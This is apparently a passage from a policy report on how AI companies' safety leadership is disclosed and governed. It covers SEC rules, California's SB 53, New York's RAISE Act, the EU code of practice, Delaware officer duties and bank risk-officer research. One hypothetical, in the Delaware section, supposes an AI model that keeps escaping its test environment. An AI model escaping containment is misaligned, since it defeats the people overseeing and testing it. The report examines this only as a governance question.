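An earlier proposal, from May 2026, would let about 80% of public companies report on three named officers instead of five, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026). It would not apply to Alphabet or Meta, because it excludes companies with publicly held shares worth $2 billion or more.

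### State AI laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires such a company to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure staff carry out the other nine, and reviewing risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company. The law does not require the company to name anyone, describe a reporting line or give its head of safety any power.

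SB 53 matters more once a company has written such a power into its framework, because it must then comply with the framework. An executive who ignored a required approval could expose the company to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. The company may remove the approval requirement, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

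That sum is tiny for a frontier AI company. A company can also keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the document it publishes to comply with the law, as OpenAI has done since May 2026, which makes it less clear whether the state can enforce the voluntary promises.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required companies to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments she signed in March 2026 removed this requirement and brought the law closer to California's. The White House was then urging Congress to override state AI laws, but Cooley noted that both states' laws would stand until Congress or a court acted.

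The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats SB 53's governance requirement and also requires each large developer to give a new state office the names and contact details of three people who will answer official questions. These people could be lawyers with no say over any model. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details.

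A private developer must also tell the office who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded one only has to report owners of 50% or more. The office can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, so New York could probably make companies identify their safety leaders without passing another law.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more specific about who should do what. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets its mandatory obligations under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

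AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) divides the management of serious risks into four responsibilities. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models for the EU, presumes that a large company complies if it assigns them like this:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or a suitable independent body supervises how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
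- **Monitoring:** at least one executive who does not run research or products supports and checks this work, including by conducting risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate.

The monitoring requirement is hard to meet for a company that puts research and safety under the same executive. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese would not qualify because she is responsible for both. OpenAI could give the job to another executive or argue for a different arrangement, since the code's list describes only one accepted way to comply. Under that list, the monitoring executive should not be responsible for research or products, but lobbying is not mentioned. Google's transfer of its safety testers to the global affairs organisation therefore fits the requirement better, although the staff feared losing their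 independence.

Signatories also promise that their leaders will oversee the supply of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. No comparable rule applied when OpenAI's Superalignment team requested chips.

Much of this information goes only to the regulator. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory's safety framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility, and requires the company to notify the AI Office of the framework. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The company can remove commercially sensitive details from the summary.

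Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the Act's rules on these models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

### What Delaware officers owe

Company law has more rules about how officers must behave than about what companies must disclose about them. In Delaware, officers owe the company and its shareholders the same basic duties as directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they act, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own.

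In January 2023 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, held that an officer's duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight, which means watching for problems at the company. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst had argued that only directors had this duty.

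Laster disagreed, ruling that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather the information they need about their own areas, and must address warning signs or report them to a superior. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Other officers are usually responsible only for their own departments, but they may also have to report a sufficiently serious warning sign elsewhere.

An officer who makes an honest mistake does not break this duty. Shareholders must show bad faith, for example that the officer knew of a serious problem and deliberately ignored it. Usually they must also show that the board cannot fairly decide whether the company should sue. The court dismissed the McDonald's case in March 2023, before trial.

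Suppose a head of safety learns that a model keeps escaping from its test environment. If she is an officer, she must try to fix the problem or tell someone who can. If her manager ignores her, this duty gives her a good reason to go to the chief executive or the board. The executives she tells have the same duty. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. Those warnings look like the kind an officer must take seriously, although the reports do not establish that anyone acted in bad faith.

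Delaware law does not make clear whether a head of safety is an officer. The duty also does not require anyone to inform the public. Shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes and papers, which might show whether a warning reached the directors, but the company can often insist that shareholders keep the contents confidential.

### What an outsider can learn

The table shows what these rules guarantee to the public in December 2026 if the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full. "Framework" means the document that SB 53 requires.

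| Company | Who heads safety | Whom that person answers to | What they are paid for | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going public, with a published filing | Only if the person is an executive officer or significant employee | Not guaranteed | Only if the person is a named executive officer | The filing identifies the directors and largest voting shareholders; the framework may describe who makes safety decisions |
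| Private | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Only what the framework describes |
| Laboratory inside a listed group | Only if the person makes policy for the whole group | Not guaranteed | Only if the person is one of the parent company's named executive officers | The parent's filings identify its directors and largest voting shareholders; the framework may describe who makes safety decisions |
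| Preparing to go public, with a confidential filing | Not guaranteed until publication | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed until publication, and then only for a named executive officer | Only what the framework describes until publication |

No company in the table has to disclose the reporting line, though some do, as Meta did in its April 2026 framework. OpenAI is private, and the public learned of its new reporting line from a memo that a journalist obtained.

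A listed company's filings can be long and still disclose little about an AI laboratory it owns. The SEC's definition of an executive officer includes a subsidiary's executives only if they make policy for the parent. Koray Kavukcuoglu might qualify at Alphabet, because he runs Google DeepMind and is also Google's chief AI architect. A safety manager several levels below him almost certainly would not, so Alphabet could replace that manager without mentioning it in any filing.

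The confidential stage lets SEC staff comment on a draft before competitors see it, and lets a company abandon a listing without publishing its secrets. The company must generally publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic's S-1 was public for 24 days before its shares began trading. Until the filing is published, outsiders have no more right to information about the company than about any other private company.

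### Whether the law should require more

One reason to require more disclosure is accountability. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2018), makes firms assign each responsibility on a prescribed list to one or more senior managers, so it knows whom to question after a failure. Managers who know they could be questioned also have a personal reason to object to bad decisions and record their objections. A similar rule for AI could require each company to identify who approves releases and who checks the safety tests.

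A standard form would also make companies easier to compare. Their safety frameworks now use different terms, so readers have to work out from each one who makes the final decision on a release. The SEC set a precedent in 2023 with a rule that required listed companies to describe which managers or committees handle cybersecurity risks and whether they report to the board. The rule covered positions and expertise but not names.

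Opponents can reasonably object that naming staff would help spies and criminals find people to hack, bribe or blackmail, such as those who can approve a model's release or have access to its weights. Members of the public may also harass named staff over a harmful model or a restriction they dislike. New York's original act let companies redact their safety protocols to protect employees' privacy.

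These objections are strong for researchers and junior safety staff but much weaker for executives whose names already appear on company websites. A law could require companies to publish each role's powers and reporting line, and to give the names of less senior people only to the regulator. This would let people compare companies and give the regulator someone to question, without exposing many people to new risks.

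Paper compliance is harder to prevent. A company could give an impressive title to someone with no budget, or describe a route to the board that nobody dares to use. More disclosure can also make a document less informative. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained in *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026) that the pay rules had become so complex that they "often don't present a clear picture". The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called them a "Frankenstein monster", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*. The Chamber represents companies that would save money under simpler rules, but its point applies to any long form that lawyers complete mainly to avoid penalties.

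Independent audits could test whether a head of safety has the powers a company describes. California's legislators dropped a plan for such audits from SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*. New York's amended act does not require them either. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) called California's regime "foundational but limited" and questioned whether a law built around disclosure can deal with catastrophic risks.

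Regulators could also ask how often the head of safety objected to a release and how often someone overruled the objection. Those two numbers would be better evidence of influence than a job description. But if companies had to publish them, executives might press staff to object informally so that their objections weren't counted. A confidential report to the regulator, with an auditor free to interview the staff, would reduce that temptation.

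## What studies of executives and risk officers have measured

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind are only four companies, and people who worked there disagree about much of what happened. Economists have studied executives' influence in much larger groups of companies outside AI. Some have followed hundreds of managers from one company to another, and others have compared how banks organised their risk management before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Companies tend to change when a senior manager arrives, and banks with stronger risk management tended to lose less in the crisis. It is harder to show that the managers and risk officers caused these differences.

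### Following managers from company to company

A company may borrow heavily because of its finance chief, or because companies in its position usually do. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to separate a manager's influence from the company's by following managers who changed employers. In records of large American companies from 1969 to 1999, excluding banks, insurers and utilities, they found slightly more than 500 managers who had spent at least three years at each of two companies. These managers had worked at about 600 companies in total.

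For each decision, such as how much to borrow, they estimated an equation of this form:

decision in a given year = year effect + company effect + effect of measured conditions + manager effect + unexplained remainder

The year effect captures whatever affected all companies at once, and the company effect captures a company's lasting practices. Measured conditions include its size and cash flow. Suppose a company's debts usually equal 30% of its assets but rise to 35% under a new finance chief. She then moves to a company where debts usually equal 20% of assets, and they rise to 25% after she arrives. If nothing else explains the increases, her manager effect is five percentage points.

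Bertrand and Schoar then checked how much better the equation explained companies' behaviour once it included the managers. The table gives the share of the variation explained, adjusted for the small improvement in fit that adding any variable produces by chance.

| Decision or result | Without managers | With chief executives | With finance chiefs and other executives too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
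| Interest coverage (how easily profits cover interest payments) | 31% | 31% | 41% |
| Research and development spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Overheads relative to sales | 46% | 83% | 83% |
| Operating cash flow relative to assets | 34% | 39% | 39% |

Chief executives accounted for nearly all the improvement for dividends and overheads. For acquisitions and research spending, the executives below them added more than the chief executives did. Finance chiefs had their strongest effect on interest coverage. Division heads and chief operating officers accounted for most of the other executives' effect on acquisitions.

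Bertrand and Schoar found mixed evidence that executives below the chief executive affected overall performance. These executives seemed to affect return on assets, which accounting choices can inflate, but had no clear effect on operating cash flow, which is harder to manipulate. The study did not report separate results for chief scientists or heads of safety. Its figures on research spending are the most relevant to those roles, but they cover how much a company spends, not which projects it chooses.

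### Whether boards hire managers to fit their plans

A board that has already decided to buy its competitors may hire a manager known for acquisitions. The purchases would then look like the result of her influence, even if the company would have made them without her. Zuckerberg's recruitment of Alexandr Wang partly fits this pattern, because Zuckerberg was already dissatisfied with Meta's AI teams when he contacted Wang.

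Bertrand and Schoar tested this explanation by treating each manager as if they had joined the second company three years earlier than they did. If boards had already begun to carry out their plans, the second company should have started to resemble the manager's first company before the manager arrived, but it did not. After managers arrived, one extra acquisition a year at the first company went with about half an extra acquisition a year at the second. In the three years before they arrived, the figure was almost zero. For research spending, the corresponding figure was 0.65 after arrival and 0.09 before.

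The test does not completely rule out the objection, because a board might choose a plan and wait for the right person before starting. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this and wrote that they were not estimating a causal effect, since companies do not choose executives at random. But even if the board chose the plan, it may have needed that manager to carry it out.

Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, also followed managers between companies and studied how strongly each company was exposed to market-wide risks. They again found that individual managers mattered. The agreement is encouraging, but the method is similar, so the same objection about hiring applies.

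The method also works poorly for founders, because researchers need years when a manager was absent to estimate that manager's effect on a company. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who are among the most influential people in AI, have been there since it began, so no such years exist for them.

### Bank risk officers and losses in the crisis

Many banks employ a chief risk officer, who is supposed to identify and limit the dangers that other executives create in pursuit of profit. This makes the job a closer parallel to a head of safety than that of a finance chief. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They combined six facts about each one into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was:

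- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for such committees

Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with tail risk, the danger of very large losses, which they measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For a typical bank, that fall was 4.7%. From 1995 to 2010, banks with an index one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between banks, had tail risk about 5% lower the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, the difference was about 13%. For the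 typical bank, that would mean an average fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%.

Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. Tail risk in 2007 and 2008 was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. Ellul and Yerramilli warned readers to be "very cautious" about the size of the crisis effects, because those comparisons did not account for lasting differences between banks.

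A bank that is already cautious may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, so the officer may not be the cause of its lower risk. Comparing the same bank across years accounts for lasting differences in caution between banks, but not for changes in a bank's caution over time. To address such changes, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. They reasoned that these reforms at other banks would not directly affect the bank's own risk years later. A higher index was still associated with lower tail risk.

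But banks of similar size face similar rules and markets, which may have both prompted the reforms and reduced risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli thought it very difficult to separate the explanations. They concluded only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

Their index also combines the risk officer's position with the board's supervision. When they separated the two for the crisis years, higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid risk officer, and lower tail risk and fewer bad loans mainly with better supervision by the board. When they compared banks with themselves over time, neither had a clear link with tail risk. The pay figures were also partly guesses. Banks had to disclose the pay of five executives, and the risk officer was one of them in only about a fifth of cases. In the other cases, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that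 the officer earned slightly less than the fifth person on the list.

They also found that banks with large losses in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks in the following years. A damaging incident may therefore be weak evidence that a company will give its risk officer more power.

### Whether the risk officer answers to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 American banks. They found no clear link between whether a bank had a risk officer among its top executives in 2006 and the return on its shares from July 2007 to December 2008.

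The study had information on reporting lines for only 85 of these banks, mostly larger ones. The risk officer reported directly to the board of directors at seven and to the chief executive at six. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, the study compared share returns through the end of 2008 with those of banks that had neither arrangement. Returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

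These differences are very large, but they depend on only 13 banks. The published statistics imply that the advantage of reporting to the board is plausibly between about 7 and 41 points, and the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive between almost nothing and 55 points. One or two unusual banks could have changed either result considerably.

Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with a risk committee had better returns than banks without one only if the committee met often. In their main estimate, it had to meet more than six times a year. The average committee met about four times.

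The governance data came from 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines. But a board that already worried about risk might have both asked to hear directly from its risk officer and discouraged dangerous lending. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no valid statistical method for ruling out such hidden causes.

Researchers disagree about the value of financial expertise on the board. Ellul and Yerramilli counted it as a strength in their index. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance did no better in the crisis, and in some tests did worse. EconPol's *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024) describes earlier research that found lower losses at German banks with more competent supervisory boards. One possible reason for the disagreement is that financial experts are better at recognising a dangerous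 investment but also more confident about approving one.

### Proposals for risk officers and auditors at AI companies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in 2023 that AI companies could adopt the "three lines of defence", a model common in banking. Under this model, managers are responsible for the risks they create, a separate risk team challenges them, and internal auditors report to the board so that executives cannot suppress the auditors' findings. The EU's later code of practice describes a similar arrangement.

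Schuett also argued for internal auditors, who he thought could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. At OpenAI in 2023, such a team could have checked Murati's and Sutskever's allegations before the directors voted. But it would have needed the directors' protection, since it would have been investigating the chief executive.

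In the same year, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposed safety and governance practices. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every proposal, including a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Almost all of them supported testing models for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit them. The survey is a useful record of what experts wanted before most companies had published safety frameworks. But respondents could approve of every practice without deciding which were worth the money and effort, and their approval is not evidence that a risk officer would prevent an accident.

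### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the results for four of them, with overall scores out of 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Criticism of who decides |
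|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B- | It weakened its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | C | It is unclear which internal body can stop a release without the executives' consent |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | The framework gives the board no power over releases |

The reviewers credited Anthropic for having a Responsible Scaling Officer. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. It also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group.

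The grades rest mainly on public documents and on answers to the institute's questionnaire, which all four companies in the table completed. The institute acknowledged that it could not check individual claims and had to assume that official reports were true. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed. The institute also gives companies credit for answering the questionnaire and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a company with a strong head of safety could reasonably decline to do either.

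None of the indicators measures one person's influence. The governance area has four indicators, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing. The reviewers also considered who is responsible for risk under each safety framework, but two companies with identical frameworks would look the same even if one chief executive always followed the head of safety's advice and the other always ignored it. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades predate OpenAI's merger of safety and research, its dismissal of three safety researchers and Google's transfer of its safety testers.

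### How far the bank findings apply to AI companies

Ellul and Yerramilli argued that banks need strong risk managers because outsiders struggle to tell profits earned through skill from profits earned by taking risks that have not yet gone wrong. Outsiders have a similar problem judging AI companies. A company can earn money from a model for months before anyone discovers a serious weakness in it, and outsiders see little of how the company tested it.

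Theory also offers a reason to think individuals might matter more in AI. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that managers in complex environments devote their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise, so two similar companies can behave very differently because of who runs them. Developing frontier AI is complex, but nobody has tested the theory on frontier AI companies.

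The statistical results are harder to apply to AI companies. Researchers can count a bank's bad loans and track its share price, but they have no comparable measure of how close an AI company has come to causing a catastrophe. The nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* would also be far too few for a study like those of banks, even if all of them disclosed their reporting lines. The bank studies measured losses to shareholders, and a risk officer who protects an AI company's shareholders might still allow too much danger to everyone else.

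Bank governance is also still disputed, so it is an unsettled model for AI companies to copy. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026) argue in *Bank Governance* that policymakers learned the wrong lessons from the 2008 crisis about how to govern banks. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, so having one did not by itself prevent heavy losses.

The finding about reporting lines would matter most for AI companies, because OpenAI's interim head of safety systems is several levels below the board. The bank evidence gives some support for having a risk officer report directly to the board, but the sample is too small to predict how much this would help. Aebi and colleagues warned that a stronger risk officer might reduce a bank's performance in normal times. An AI company would quickly notice a delayed release, but it might not be able to tell that a stronger risk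 officer had prevented an accident.
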